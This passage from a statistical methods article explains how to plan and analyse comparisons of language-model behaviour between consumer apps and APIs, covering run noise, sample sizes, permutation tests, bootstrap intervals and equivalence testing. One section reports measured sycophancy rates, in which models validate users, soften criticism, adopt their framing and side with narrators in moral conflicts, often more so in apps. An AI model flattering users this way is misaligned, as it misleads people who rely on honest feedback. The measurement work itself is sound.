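Recent studies seem to disagree about whether repeating questions is worthwhile. Wang found that run-to-run noise is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions, so averaging several runs makes a comparison much more sensitive. Messing found that on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, asking every question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the same number of calls mainly on new questions.

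Messing estimated the accuracy of individual models, and about 80% of the variance came from some questions being harder than others. Wang compared models on the same questions, which cancels much of that variance. Comparing channels is similar to Wang's case, and even more of the variance should cancel if both channels run the same model. But for a fixed total number of runs, adding new prompts reduces the variance of the average gap between channels at least as much as repeating the same prompts does.

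The evaluator doesn't have to repeat every prompt. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation with 1,100 runs available for 880 coding tasks. Every task is run once, and the remaining 220 runs repeat randomly chosen tasks. On recorded results from a coding benchmark, in 15 of 16 cases this gave narrower confidence intervals than choosing runs at random, with a median reduction in width of 30.6%. The method estimates one model's score on a fixed set of planned runs, so this improvement may not carry over to estimating the difference between channels.

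In the example above, running 400 prompts and repeating a random 100 of them would give a standard error of 2.7 points for $\tau$ = 0.15 and 3.0 for $\tau$ = 0.30. The first is no better than running 250 prompts twice and the second is slightly better, but in both cases the noise floor would be estimated from only 100 pairs per channel. Partial repetition is most useful when she has more prompts than she can run twice. She must choose the repeated prompts at random before she sees any results, because repeating only the mismatches would bias the noise floor.

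### A sample size for a five-point gap

By convention, a study should have an 80% chance of detecting the smallest gap that matters, $\delta$, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. This requires a standard error of $\delta/2.8$, where 2.8 is the sum of the two corresponding values of the normal distribution, 1.96 and 0.84. The number of prompts is then

$$n = \frac{2.8^2}{\delta^2}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{v_{\text{app}} + v_{\text{API}}}{K}\right)$$

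For a five-point gap with $\tau$ = 0.15 and the same run variances, the formula gives the numbers below. The last column assumes 150 app runs every three hours, the limit Wang, Baumann and colleagues set themselves when comparing the two channels. An app may allow more or fewer.

| Runs per prompt on each channel | Prompts | App runs | Hours of app collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,013 | 1,013 | 20 |
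| 2 | 542 | 1,084 | 22 |
| 3 | 385 | 1,155 | 23 |
| 5 | 260 | 1,300 | 26 |

Halving the gap to be detected quadruples the number of prompts and hours needed. With two runs per prompt, detecting a 2.5-point gap would take 2,167 prompts and 87 hours, while detecting a ten-point gap would take 136 prompts and less than six hours.

Miller suggests that new evaluations should contain at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which detecting a three-point difference between two models takes 969. That number should be 727, because the variances and correlation he assumes give a $\tau^2$ of 1/12, not 1/9. More importantly for comparing channels, the example assumes no run noise. With the run variance of 1/6 that Miller uses elsewhere, a comparison with one run per question would need about 3,600 questions.

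The evaluator needs her own estimates of these variances because they differ between tasks. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), for example, attributes between 10% and 34% of the variance in outputs to run noise. Messing recommends a small pilot study. Two runs of each pilot prompt are enough to estimate the run variance, which is half the share of prompts whose two runs disagree.

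Estimating $\tau^2$ is harder because the observed gaps also contain run noise. In the example, with two runs per prompt, the gaps would have a variance of 0.1725, of which 0.15 is run noise. Unless the evaluator subtracts that noise, she will plan for nearly twice as many prompts as she needs. Wang tested this correction on a set of mathematics problems with five runs each. Without it, the estimate was off by about 70% even with 2,000 resampled questions.

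A pilot of 50 prompts would estimate $\tau^2$ with a standard error of roughly 0.04, which is larger than the true value of 0.0225, and the estimate could be negative. Planning for a larger $\tau$ is safer. With $\tau$ = 0.30, detecting a five-point gap requires 754 prompts with two runs each, which takes 30 hours to collect through the app.

### When app runs cost more

Because app runs cost more time than API runs, there is no reason to use the same number on both channels. Let $c_{\text{app}}$ and $c_{\text{API}}$ be the cost of a run on each. For a given budget per prompt, the evaluator wants to minimise $v_{\text{app}}/K_{\text{app}} + v_{\text{API}}/K_{\text{API}}$. At the minimum, the last unit of money reduces the variance equally on both channels, so

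$$\frac{v_{\text{app}}}{c_{\text{app}}K_{\text{app}}^2} = \frac{v_{\text{API}}}{c_{\text{API}}K_{\text{API}}^2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{K_{\text{API}}}{K_{\text{app}}} = \sqrt{\frac{v_{\text{API}}}{v_{\text{app}}}\cdot\frac{c_{\text{app}}}{c_{\text{API}}}}$$

If the run variances are equal and an app run costs 25 times as much as an API run, she should use five API runs for every app run. With two app runs and ten API runs per prompt, she needs 354 prompts instead of 542 to detect a five-point gap, and app collection takes 14 hours instead of 22. More API runs would help little, because she would need 307 prompts even with an unlimited number. She should still spread the API runs over the same period as the app runs.

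If only runs cost money, one app run on each of as many prompts as possible is the most precise design. But someone also has to write and check each prompt. With $c_0$ for that cost, minimising the variance for a given total budget leads to

$$K_{\text{app}} = \sqrt{\frac{v_{\text{app}}}{\tau^2}\cdot\frac{c_0}{c_{\text{app}}}}$$

When a new prompt takes as many resources as one app run, this gives 2.6 runs for $\tau$ = 0.15 and 1.3 for $\tau$ = 0.30. Two runs is a reasonable compromise and the minimum needed to estimate a noise floor.

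### Claims that need more runs per prompt

Two runs per prompt are enough for an average over hundreds of prompts, but they give very little information about any one prompt. The evaluator needs about 28 runs per channel to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between refusal rates of 60% and 25% on the filing-cabinet question alone. She needs about 90 per channel if the rates are 50% and 30%.

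Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, simulated similar comparisons for the number of brands a model recommends. Five runs detected a large difference on a single prompt only 15% to 19% of the time, and detecting it 80% of the time took 15 to 25 runs. These figures need some caution because Żatuchin is affiliated with a company that uses the method in a commercial product. He also withdrew the fixed run counts recommended in the first version because synthetic data had entered the analysis. But the general result agrees with the calculation above.

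*Position* (2025), which argues for grounding AI evaluations in a theory of capability, proposes running each question a few times and then dividing the remaining runs in proportion to each question's estimated standard deviation, so that the questions that vary most get the most runs. This can badly bias the results when the initial pilot is very small. Suppose every prompt has a refusal rate of 10%, and an evaluator runs each prompt twice, then gives eight more runs only to prompts with one refusal in the first two. Most prompts will have no refusals in the pilot and get no more runs, so their estimated rate stays at zero. If she averages all the runs for each prompt and then averages across prompts, she will report a refusal rate of about 4%. She can avoid this by using the pilot only for planning and giving every prompt some new runs.

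Rare behaviours also take many runs to detect. If a prompt produces a dangerous answer 5% of the time, two runs will miss it nine times out of ten, and it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Detecting a difference between average rates of 1% and 2% takes at least 2,300 runs per channel, even if these are spread over many prompts.

Ratings with two separate peaks pose a similar problem. Scarso and colleagues found a 13-to-2 split in Grok's web ratings in February. With that split, two runs would show both peaks only 23% of the time, and it would take 21 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the smaller one.

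More runs per prompt also help when the evaluator uses the excess difference to look for channel effects that cancel out in the average gap. For yes-or-no outcomes, the excess is a squared gap, and repeats reduce the noise in a squared gap faster than the noise in an average. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI judges, where more repeats at a fixed total budget leave the linear part of the noise unchanged but reduce the quadratic part.

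If the channel has no effect and every prompt has a run variance of 0.15, the standard error of the average excess is 1.6 percentage points for 250 prompts run twice and 0.9 points for 100 prompts run five times. If $\tau$ = 0.15 and the average gap is zero, the true excess is 2.25 points, and only the design with five runs per prompt has a fair chance of detecting it.

### Three app runs against one API run

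Klem and Peters collected 57,000 answers from four models, one of the largest samples of any direct comparison. They submitted each prompt three times in the app but only once through the API at its default settings. For the three models that allowed it, they also submitted each prompt once at temperature 0.

The prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In 1,000 of the posts, the forum had blamed the poster. An AI judge checked each answer to these posts for three kinds of sycophancy: validating the user's feelings or behaviour, softening criticism (indirectness), and accepting the user's framing. For another 1,000 conflicts, the models gave a one-word verdict on each side's version of events. Klem and Peters counted a model as morally sycophantic if it sided with the narrator both times. The table shows the rate of each kind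 of sycophancy, first through the API and then averaged over the three app runs.

| | Validation | Indirectness | Framing | Moral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 96.2% → 96.4% | 74.8% → 92.3% | 62.8% → 92.7% | 20.4% → 44.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.5% → 92.7% | 33.1% → 64.3% | 44.9% → 59.9% | 22.1% → 38.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.4% → 89.3% | 39.4% → 60.6% | 63.4% → 58.9% | 11.1% → 20.9% |
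| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.7% → 89.8% | 40.3% → 45.9% | 62.0% → 63.1% | 82.3% → 43.0% |

Of the 16 differences, 13 were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and in 11 of these the app was more sycophantic. The largest odds ratio was 7.56, for ChatGPT's framing (95% confidence interval 6.22 to 9.20). An odds ratio compares the odds of a behaviour, which are its rate divided by the rate of its absence. It can make a difference look larger than the rates do. Here the higher rate, 92.7%, is only about one and a half times the lower, 62.8%.

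The largest gap in percentage points went the other way, with DeepSeek morally sycophantic in 82.3% of conflicts through the API but only 43.0% in the app (odds ratio 0.16). Klem and Peters suggest that DeepSeek's development in a culture that values social harmony may partly explain this, but that would not explain why its API and app differed so much.

The three app runs agreed closely on average. Klem and Peters compared each run separately with the API and reached the same conclusion all three times for 15 of the 16 differences. The exception was Gemini's framing, where the gaps were −5.2, −3.0 and −5.2 points and the second was not significant.

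Individual answers were less stable. Klem and Peters report how often all three app runs got the same score. To compare this with test-retest agreement, let $U$ be the share of prompts where all three runs agree. On each of the other prompts, a yes-or-no score means that exactly one of the three pairs of runs agrees. The share of agreeing pairs is therefore $U + (1-U)/3$, and the run variance, which is half the share of disagreeing pairs, is $(1-U)/3$.

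| | Unanimous | Agreement between two runs | Run variance in the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 87.5% | 91.7% | 0.042 |
| Indirectness | 66.5% | 77.7% | 0.112 |
| Framing | 73.5% | 82.3% | 0.088 |
| Moral | 91.4% | 94.3% | 0.029 |

These variances are all below the 0.15 assumed earlier, so such a study may need fewer runs than the sample-size table suggests. But the data include no corresponding figures for the API, so they are not enough to calculate its noise floor or the excess difference between the channels.

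The missing repeats also make it impossible to tell how much the channel effect varies across prompts. For Claude's moral verdicts, the confidence interval for a single app run against the API implies that the observed gaps have a variance of about 0.16. If Claude's app is as repeatable as the average of the four, its run noise accounts for 0.03 of that. The other 0.13 combines API run noise with real variation in the channel effect. If the API were as repeatable as the app, $\tau$ would be about 0.3, twice the value in the main example, and a future study of moral sycophancy should then favour more prompts over more runs.

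The agreement between the three comparisons is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all three used the same API answers. If those answers were by chance unusually critical of the users, all three gaps would be too large. But run noise cannot explain gaps of 15 to 39 points. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is at most 0.25, so the standard error from run noise in an API average over 1,000 prompts is at most 1.6 points. Run noise is a more plausible explanation for the two smallest significant gaps, Gemini's framing and DeepSeek's indirectness.

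The API rates for those two at temperature 0 were 63.5% and 40.2%, almost the same as at the default setting, which is some reassurance. But answers at temperature 0 can't replace repeated runs, because changing the temperature can change the behaviour itself. DeepSeek's moral sycophancy rose from 82.3% to 88.9% at temperature 0. For this reason, Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise.

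Klem and Peters ran each prompt three times in the app and once through the API, although the cost formula assigns more runs to the API. Two app runs and five API runs per prompt would have cut the variance due to run noise by almost half, assuming run variance is equal in both channels, and provided a noise floor for each. This would also have saved 3,000 of the 9,000 app runs per model, or 60 hours of collection at 150 runs every three hours.

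## Testing whether the difference exceeds the noise

With runs from both channels, the evaluator can decide whether the app and the API differ by more than chance would explain. The order of her decisions matters, because choices she makes after seeing the results can bias the verdict. The steps are:

1. Before looking at any results, name the outcome and the equivalence margin, which is the largest channel effect she will treat as negligible.
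2. Estimate the gap between the channels, with a 95% confidence interval.
3. Test whether chance alone could plausibly produce a gap that large.
4. Correct for the number of tests.
5. Report a verdict. The channels are "equivalent" if the data rule out a gap as large as the margin. They are "different" if the corrected test finds a gap and the data do not rule out one as large as the margin. Otherwise the result is "undecided".

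Evaluators often set no margin and treat a non-significant test as proof that two systems are the same, but a small study may miss a real difference. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 16 published claims that a compressed model (one made smaller so it costs less to run) performs as well as the original. None of the claims had a numerical margin stated in advance.

The equivalence margin should depend on what the result is for. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of 5 percentage points because the groups of models it compared were 30 to 48 points apart, then repeated the test with margins of 3 and 7 points. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) also used 5 points, but this was the smallest effect the study counted as meaningful. Its finding of equivalence is therefore compatible with an effect of about that size, as the paper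 acknowledges.

An evaluator who has already seen the data can still report the smallest equivalence margin the data would support. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) treats this margin as a limit on how large the effect could be, not as proof of equivalence, and calls the result inconclusive if the limit is too wide to be useful.

### Shuffling the channel labels

If the channel has no effect on a prompt, it makes no difference which runs carry the label "API" and which carry "app". A permutation test uses this fact. For each prompt, the evaluator pools all the runs, reassigns the labels at random, with as many for each channel as before, and recomputes the excess difference. She then averages the excess over all prompts. After repeating this $B$ times, she counts the number of shuffles, $b$, whose average is at least as large as the real one. The p-value is

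$$p = \frac{b+1}{B+1}$$

The permutation test is valid because, if both sets of answers come from the same distribution, every way of dividing them into two groups is equally likely. The ones added to the numerator and denominator of the p-value count the real arrangement as one of the possible shuffles. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) uses a similar test to compare a model's answers to an original and an altered prompt.

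The evaluator has to shuffle answers within each prompt, because moving them between the ibuprofen and filing-cabinet questions would add the differences between those questions to the noise.

With a single prompt, the number of runs limits how small the p-value can be. Six runs can be assigned to the two channels, three to each, in 20 ways. Swapping the channel labels does not change the excess difference, so at least two of the 20 assignments are as extreme as the real one, and $p$ cannot be below 2/20, or 0.10.

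| Runs per channel | Ways to assign the labels | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |

In the earlier ibuprofen example, the real division of the six answers has the largest excess of all 20 possible divisions, but $p$ is still 0.10. The evaluator would need at least four runs per channel to get a significant result from that question alone.

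Adding prompts removes this limit, because the evaluator shuffles each prompt's runs separately and the numbers of possible arrangements multiply. With three runs per channel, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01 for two prompts and 0.001 for three. The arrangements soon become too numerous to list, so she can draw a random sample of them, as *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) suggests. With 10,000 shuffles, a p-value near 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.002.

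*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) used a test of this kind to check whether companies that host Meta's open Llama models serve them unaltered. It measured the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which both had the same token. If the difference between two answers is defined as 1 minus their similarity, the test statistic is twice the excess difference. With 25 prompts and an average of ten samples per prompt from each source, the test typically detected alterations such as compression or watermarking about 77% of the time. It found that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints differed from Meta's published model.

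This test is less useful for comparing an app with an API, because it is sensitive to any difference in wording. A system prompt that makes the app chattier would probably produce a significant result, even if both channels gave the same advice. The evaluator should therefore apply the permutation test to the outcome she named in advance. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a version that uses the probabilities a model assigns to its first token, but consumer apps do not normally show these.

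A small p-value from the permutation test means that the channel affects the outcome on at least some prompts, but it does not show how large the effect is or which channel has the higher average. To test the average gap, the evaluator can randomly keep or reverse the sign of each prompt's observed gap, which is equivalent to swapping the two channels for that prompt, then average the gaps and repeat the process many times. The p-value is the share of these reshuffled averages that are at least as far from zero as the real one. *Does a Large Language Model Really Speak in Human-Like Language?* (2025) describes this method step by step, but its final step counts the reshuffled values that are smaller than the real one, which gives 1 minus the p-value.

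### The paired bootstrap and the mixed-effects model

The evaluator can estimate the size of the gap with a paired bootstrap. She first computes the gap for each prompt, for example the API's accuracy over five runs minus the app's. She then draws $n$ prompts at random, with replacement, from her set of $n$ and averages their gaps. She repeats this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the averages form the confidence interval. The method is called "paired" because each prompt's runs from both channels are kept together when it is drawn.

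With many prompts, the interval is close to the average gap plus or minus 1.96 times the usual paired standard error, which *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives as

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\hat d_i - \bar d\right)^2}$$

where $\bar d$ is the average of the gaps. If the runs are independent, the standard error covers both the run-to-run noise and the variation in the channel effect across prompts.

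Resampling individual answers instead of prompts would make the interval too narrow, because five answers to one question provide less information than answers to five questions. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, therefore resamples each question with all its answers. Prompts that are versions of one question should also be resampled together. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) does this in two of its three test sets, which contain six paraphrases of each question.

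A mixed-effects model is another way to estimate the gap. It breaks each score down into separate influences. The model that Wang and colleagues used for their main result is, in slightly simplified notation,

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x + b_j + c_j x + u_k + w_i + \varepsilon$$

$y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and $x$ is 1 for the API and 0 for the app. $\beta_1$ is the average channel gap. The next terms let benchmarks differ in difficulty ($b_j$) and in channel gap ($c_j$), systems differ in ability ($u_k$), and prompts differ in difficulty ($w_i$). The last term, $\varepsilon$, is whatever remains. The model treats each of these influences as a random draw from a normal distribution and estimates how much it varies.

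### An average gap of 3.4 points

Wang and colleagues tested seven systems on nine benchmarks. On average, the API was 3.4 percentage points more accurate than the app, and its test-retest agreement was 2.1 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 2.4).

| System | Accuracy gap (API minus app), points | Test-retest agreement, API | Test-retest agreement, app |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 4.6 | 96.5% | 90.9% |
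| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 4.3 | 97.1% | 96.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.7 | 96.7% | 95.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | 97.8% | 96.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.4 | 98.4% | 97.8% |
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 2.4 | 95.0% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 1.9 | 96.8% | 95.2% |

The mixed-effects model gives a gap of 3.40 points, with a confidence interval of 1.22 to 5.58. The paired bootstrap gives a gap of 3.19 points, with an interval of 2.81 to 3.58, less than a fifth as wide. The two methods use the same answers but generalise to different things.

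The bootstrap resamples prompts but keeps the nine benchmarks and seven systems fixed, so its interval shows how much the result might change with new prompts from the same benchmarks. The mixed-effects model treats the nine benchmarks as a sample from a larger population, so its interval covers the average gap on other benchmarks like them. For that purpose there are only nine observations, ranging from 0.3 points on ARC, a set of school science questions, to 11.9 on AITA, a test of moral sycophancy. Their standard deviation is about 3.5 points, and dividing it by the square root of nine gives a standard error of about 1.2, close to the model's 1.11.

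The narrow interval is appropriate for judging whether these benchmark scores carry over to the app. The wide one is appropriate for claims about benchmarks in general, but it is still slightly too narrow because it uses the normal distribution. A t-distribution, which is better suited to only nine benchmarks, gives an interval of roughly 0.8 to 6.0. This still excludes zero, but AITA has a large influence on the estimate. The average gap on the other eight benchmarks is 2.4 points.

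The bootstrap interval may also be too narrow for the uncertainty it is meant to measure. Wang and colleagues resampled the prompts separately for each system, although all seven systems answered the same questions. If the app does badly on the same questions for several systems, the results contain less independent information than separate resampling implies. Using the same resampled prompts for all seven systems would avoid the problem.

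Neither interval covers errors in the scoring, which matter more when an AI judge rates the answers. Messing found that averaging over several judges reduced the variance more than any other single change. By contrast, *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) found that repeated answers varied 1.6 to 3.1 times as much as repeated gradings. It collected answers through web interfaces three times and graded each set three times. Both findings can be true because a judge can score consistently and still disagree with other judges.

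Wang and colleagues also conclude that switching from the API to the app can reduce performance as much as "downgrading a full model version". They base this on GPT 5.4 Thinking, whose average gap across the nine benchmarks was 5.0 points (standard error 1.9). They compare that gap with the average size of the difference between GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 without reasoning, both through the API, which was 4.5 points (standard error 1.6). But this second average is calculated without regard to which version did better. The newer version scored 1.3 points lower on average, so going back to the older one would not have been a downgrade on these benchmarks.

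### Sixty-three tests at once

Seven systems and nine benchmarks make 63 comparisons. Even if the channel had no effect, an evaluator using the usual 5% threshold would expect about three significant results. She therefore needs to correct for the number of tests, including those she does not plan to report.

Wang and colleagues used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results to 5%. The evaluator sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank $r$ for which

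$$p_{(r)} \le \frac{r}{m} \times 0.05$$

She then counts that result and all those with smaller p-values as significant. In this study, 43 cells had a p-value below 0.05. The largest, 0.0355 for Gemini 3 Flash Thinking on MMLU, was just above its threshold of 43/63 × 0.05 = 0.0341. The next largest, 0.0242, was below its threshold of 0.0333, so 42 cells were significant. The API scored higher in all but two of these, both for GPT 5.3 Instant (on HellaSwag and BBQ), where the app scored higher.

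Holm's procedure is stricter than Benjamini-Hochberg because it limits the chance of even one false positive. With the same p-values, 30 cells remain significant under Holm. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a survey of where the channels differ, but Holm is safer if a single false claim would be a serious problem.

The study also compared the two channels' rankings of the seven systems. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.52 across the nine benchmarks. It ranged from 0.07 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to 0.96 on both TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and AA-Omniscience.

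The rank correlation also needs a noise floor. On GSM8K, all seven systems scored between 97.9% and 99.1% through the API, so small chance errors could change their order. The evaluator could split the API runs into two groups, rank the systems in each, and correlate the two rankings. If that correlation were also well below 1, the average rank correlation of 0.52 would overstate the effect of the channel.

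One reversal that Wang and colleagues highlight is within the noise. On WinoGrande, Claude Sonnet beat Claude Haiku by 5.1 points through the API, while Haiku led by 0.7 points in the app. Based on the app's test-retest agreement, the standard error of Haiku's lead is about 1 point, so the app results do not show which model is better. Sonnet's advantage was still much smaller in the app than through the API, by more than noise would explain.

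### When a whole run shifts together

The p-values for the 63 cells come from a simpler mixed-effects model that accounts only for the channel and each prompt's difficulty. It treats all other variation as independent noise, which means assuming that the noise averages out over all 665 responses per channel (133 prompts with five runs each).

That assumption fails if something affects every answer in a run, such as when the provider routes one account to a weaker version of the model for an afternoon. Each run is then one cluster, like each batch of conversations in Kirgis et al., and five runs provide only five observations of whatever differs between accounts, days or routes.

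To check whether the answers are independent, the evaluator can compare how much the gap varies between whole runs with how much it would vary if they were. For a fixed set of prompts, the expected standard error is the square root of the run-noise term in the earlier variance formula, $(v_{\text{app}} + v_{\text{API}})/(nK)$. For GPT 5.4 Thinking on WinoGrande, test-retest agreement was 95.9% through the API and 77.5% in the app, so the variances are 0.0205 for the API and 0.1125 for the app. With 133 prompts and five runs, the expected standard error is 1.4 points, but the actual standard error across the five runs was 4.9 points.

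The table compares this prediction with the two standard errors that Wang and colleagues report for each cell. All figures are in percentage points.

| System and benchmark | Gap (API minus app) | SE if answers are independent | SE, item model | SE across runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 Thinking, WinoGrande | 19.0 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 4.9 |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking, TruthfulQA | 4.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
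| GPT 5.4 Thinking, MMLU | 4.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| GPT 5.3 Instant, MMLU | 2.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT 5.3 Instant, BBQ | −2.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Claude Haiku, AITA | 28.4 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

A standard error from five runs is imprecise, so one large value could be chance, but the study as a whole shows a clear pattern. For the two ChatGPT systems on the six general capability benchmarks, the variance across runs averages about four times what independent answers would produce. For ChatGPT on the other three benchmarks, and for Claude and Gemini overall, the variance is close to what independent answers would produce.

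The largest discrepancy is for GPT 5.4 Thinking on WinoGrande, where the variance is 12 times the prediction. A correlation of only 0.083 between the 133 answers in a run would be enough to produce this, by the formula used earlier for long conversations, $1 + (m-1)\rho$. One bad run could also explain it. If four app runs had scored 80% and the fifth 55%, they would average the reported 75% and have a standard error of 5 points. The actual run scores may have been quite different, so an evaluator should publish the accuracy of every run.

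Treating each run as one observation makes the estimates much less certain. The evaluator computes the average gap in each of the $R$ runs, then divides the mean of these gaps by its standard error. The result is compared to a t-distribution with $R-1$ degrees of freedom. For five runs, the 95% interval is the mean plus or minus 2.78 standard errors. On WinoGrande, this interval is 5 to 33 points, compared with 16 to 22 from the item model. The channels still differ, but the app might be only 5 points worse.

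On MMLU, whether the 4-point gap for GPT 5.4 Thinking is significant depends on the method. The item model gives $p$ = .0006, while a later table of system-prompt experiments gives $p$ = .0702 for the same comparison. The second value is consistent with a test on whole runs, because 4.0 divided by 1.8 is 2.2, which gives a p-value between about 0.06 and 0.09, depending on whether the test pairs the runs. The later table covers 45 of the 63 cells, and its p-values leave 25 significant differences after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction across those 45, compared with 32 for the same cells under the item model.

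The overall gap is much more reliable than the gaps in individual cells. Even if each run counts as one observation, the average over all 63 cells has a standard error of about 0.14 points for these prompts, assuming the cells' errors are independent. One bad ChatGPT run on WinoGrande has little effect on that average.

The item model also assumes that the channel has the same effect on every prompt in a benchmark, which makes its standard errors too small for claims about new prompts. More independent runs would not fix this. On AITA, the width of the bootstrap interval implies a standard error of about 3 points for a typical system, while the item model gives 1.3 to 1.8. Wang and colleagues limit their claim to a fixed set of questions, so this does not undermine it, but the cell p-values do not apply to other questions of the same kind.

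### What the account and request checks cover

Wang and colleagues' checks on accounts, fresh requests and collection times cannot explain the ChatGPT results on WinoGrande and MMLU. The account and request checks used only BBQ, where ChatGPT's main runs varied no more than they would if each answer were independent. They also left out GPT 5.4 Thinking, the system with the largest discrepancy.

The time check included both ChatGPT systems and all nine benchmarks. But the study collected all five WinoGrande runs for ChatGPT on 8 March, so the day of the week cannot explain why they differed. Differences between accounts are a plausible cause, since ChatGPT accounts differed by 3 points on BBQ. If each of the five runs used its own account, the effect of the account cannot be separated from run-to-run noise.

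### Analysing and planning around clusters

Bootstrapping whole runs works poorly when there are so few of them. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied the same problem for questions that share a source. He drew 100 mathematics problems either from 100 different templates or from ten templates with ten variants each. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points with 100 templates and 9.2 with ten. With ten templates, an ordinary 95% interval that ignored the templates contained the true score 51% of the time, and bootstrapping whole templates raised this to 85%. In a test on coding tasks from two software repositories, intervals from bootstrapping the repositories contained the true score 53% of the time, and with one repository the method always failed.

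If the evaluator submits the API and app runs in simultaneous pairs, a permutation test needs at least six pairs to reach the 5% threshold. With five pairs, there are 32 ways to assign signs to the gaps between API and app scores, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. With six, it is 0.031. The t-test can give smaller values, but only because it assumes that the gaps follow a normal distribution, which five values cannot confirm.

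*Office Comprehension Benchmark* correctly based its confidence intervals on the variation between whole collections, but had only three per model. *The Deterministic Horizon* also tested equivalence on only three run-level averages. The paper notes that pairing the results for its 5,000 problems would have been a stronger design. That is true if errors on different problems are independent, but pairing would not help with anything that affected a whole run.

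The better solution is for the evaluator to divide the five passes into 25 blocks of about 27 prompts before collecting them, and assign the blocks at random to accounts and days, instead of submitting all 133 prompts from one account in one sitting. With the same correlation of 0.083 within a block, the variance would be about three times the value expected under independence, instead of 12 times, and the standard error on WinoGrande would fall from 4.9 to about 2.5 points. This only works if the shared influence changes from block to block. If the cause is the account, five accounts still provide only five observations, so she needs more accounts.

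### Showing that the channels are equivalent

To show equivalence, the evaluator uses two one-sided tests (TOST). One tests whether she can rule out a gap at or above the margin in favour of the API, and the other tests the same for the app. If she can rule out both at the 5% level, she can conclude that the channels are equivalent within that margin. In practice, she checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely inside the margin, using 90% because each test leaves 5% at its own end.

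Wang and colleagues set no margin, but their bootstrap intervals for the average of the seven systems can illustrate the possible results with a margin of 1 point:

| Benchmark | Gap in points (95% interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.33 (−0.14 to 0.81) | Equivalent |
| HellaSwag | 0.92 (−0.01 to 1.89) | Undecided |
| MMLU | 1.57 (0.46 to 2.71) | Different, though perhaps by less than the margin |
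| GSM8K | 1.64 (1.09 to 2.20) | Different, by more than the margin |

On ARC, the 95% interval lies inside the margin, so the narrower 90% interval does too. On HellaSwag, the data are compatible with both no gap and a gap of nearly 2 points. An evaluator who looked only at significance would report "no difference" for both.

The ARC result applies only to the average of the seven systems. GPT 5.3 Instant scored 1.2 points lower in the app, while Claude Haiku scored 0.3 points higher. ARC is also easy for these models. They scored about 99% on both channels, which leaves little room for a gap, so the result is not evidence that the channels are equivalent on harder tasks.

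A difference can be detectable and still be negligible. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), listeners used a five-point scale to rate the output of two models that adjust sound settings. The 90% interval for the difference ran from 0.002 to 0.229, which excludes zero but lies within the study's equivalence margin of 0.25. An evaluator who gets a similar result when comparing channels should report them as equivalent within the margin and give the estimated difference.

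Small margins require very large samples. For a margin $m$, with $\tau^2$ again the variance of the channel effect across prompts, the number of prompts for an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the true gap is zero is

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2}{m^2}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{v_{\text{app}} + v_{\text{API}}}{K}\right)$$

With the values from the earlier planning example ($\tau$ = 0.15, a run variance of 0.15 on each channel and two runs per prompt), a 5-point margin requires 591 prompts. A 1-point margin requires 25 times as many, or nearly 15,000. Running each one twice through the app would take almost 600 hours at 150 runs every three hours. The number of prompts is higher if the true gap is not zero. Tests on which the models nearly always give the same answer need far fewer prompts.

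The required sample sizes in Singh's tables for compressed models are too small. His formula uses 0.842, which would be right if only one of the two tests could fail. When the true gap is zero, either test can fail, so the formula should use 1.282, and his sample sizes give a 60% chance of success instead of the stated 80%. For MMLU with a 2-point margin, he recommends 2,164 questions, but about 3,000 are needed.

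His data also show that two systems can have equivalent averages without being interchangeable. Among 1,707 comparisons of compressed and original models, 145 had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of these the two models got different questions right. The same can happen with two channels, so the evaluator can also set a limit for the average excess difference. For yes-or-no outcomes, the excess is a squared gap, so an upper confidence limit of 0.01 would mean that the gap on a typical prompt is at most about 10 percentage points.

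## Tracing the cause of a difference that remains

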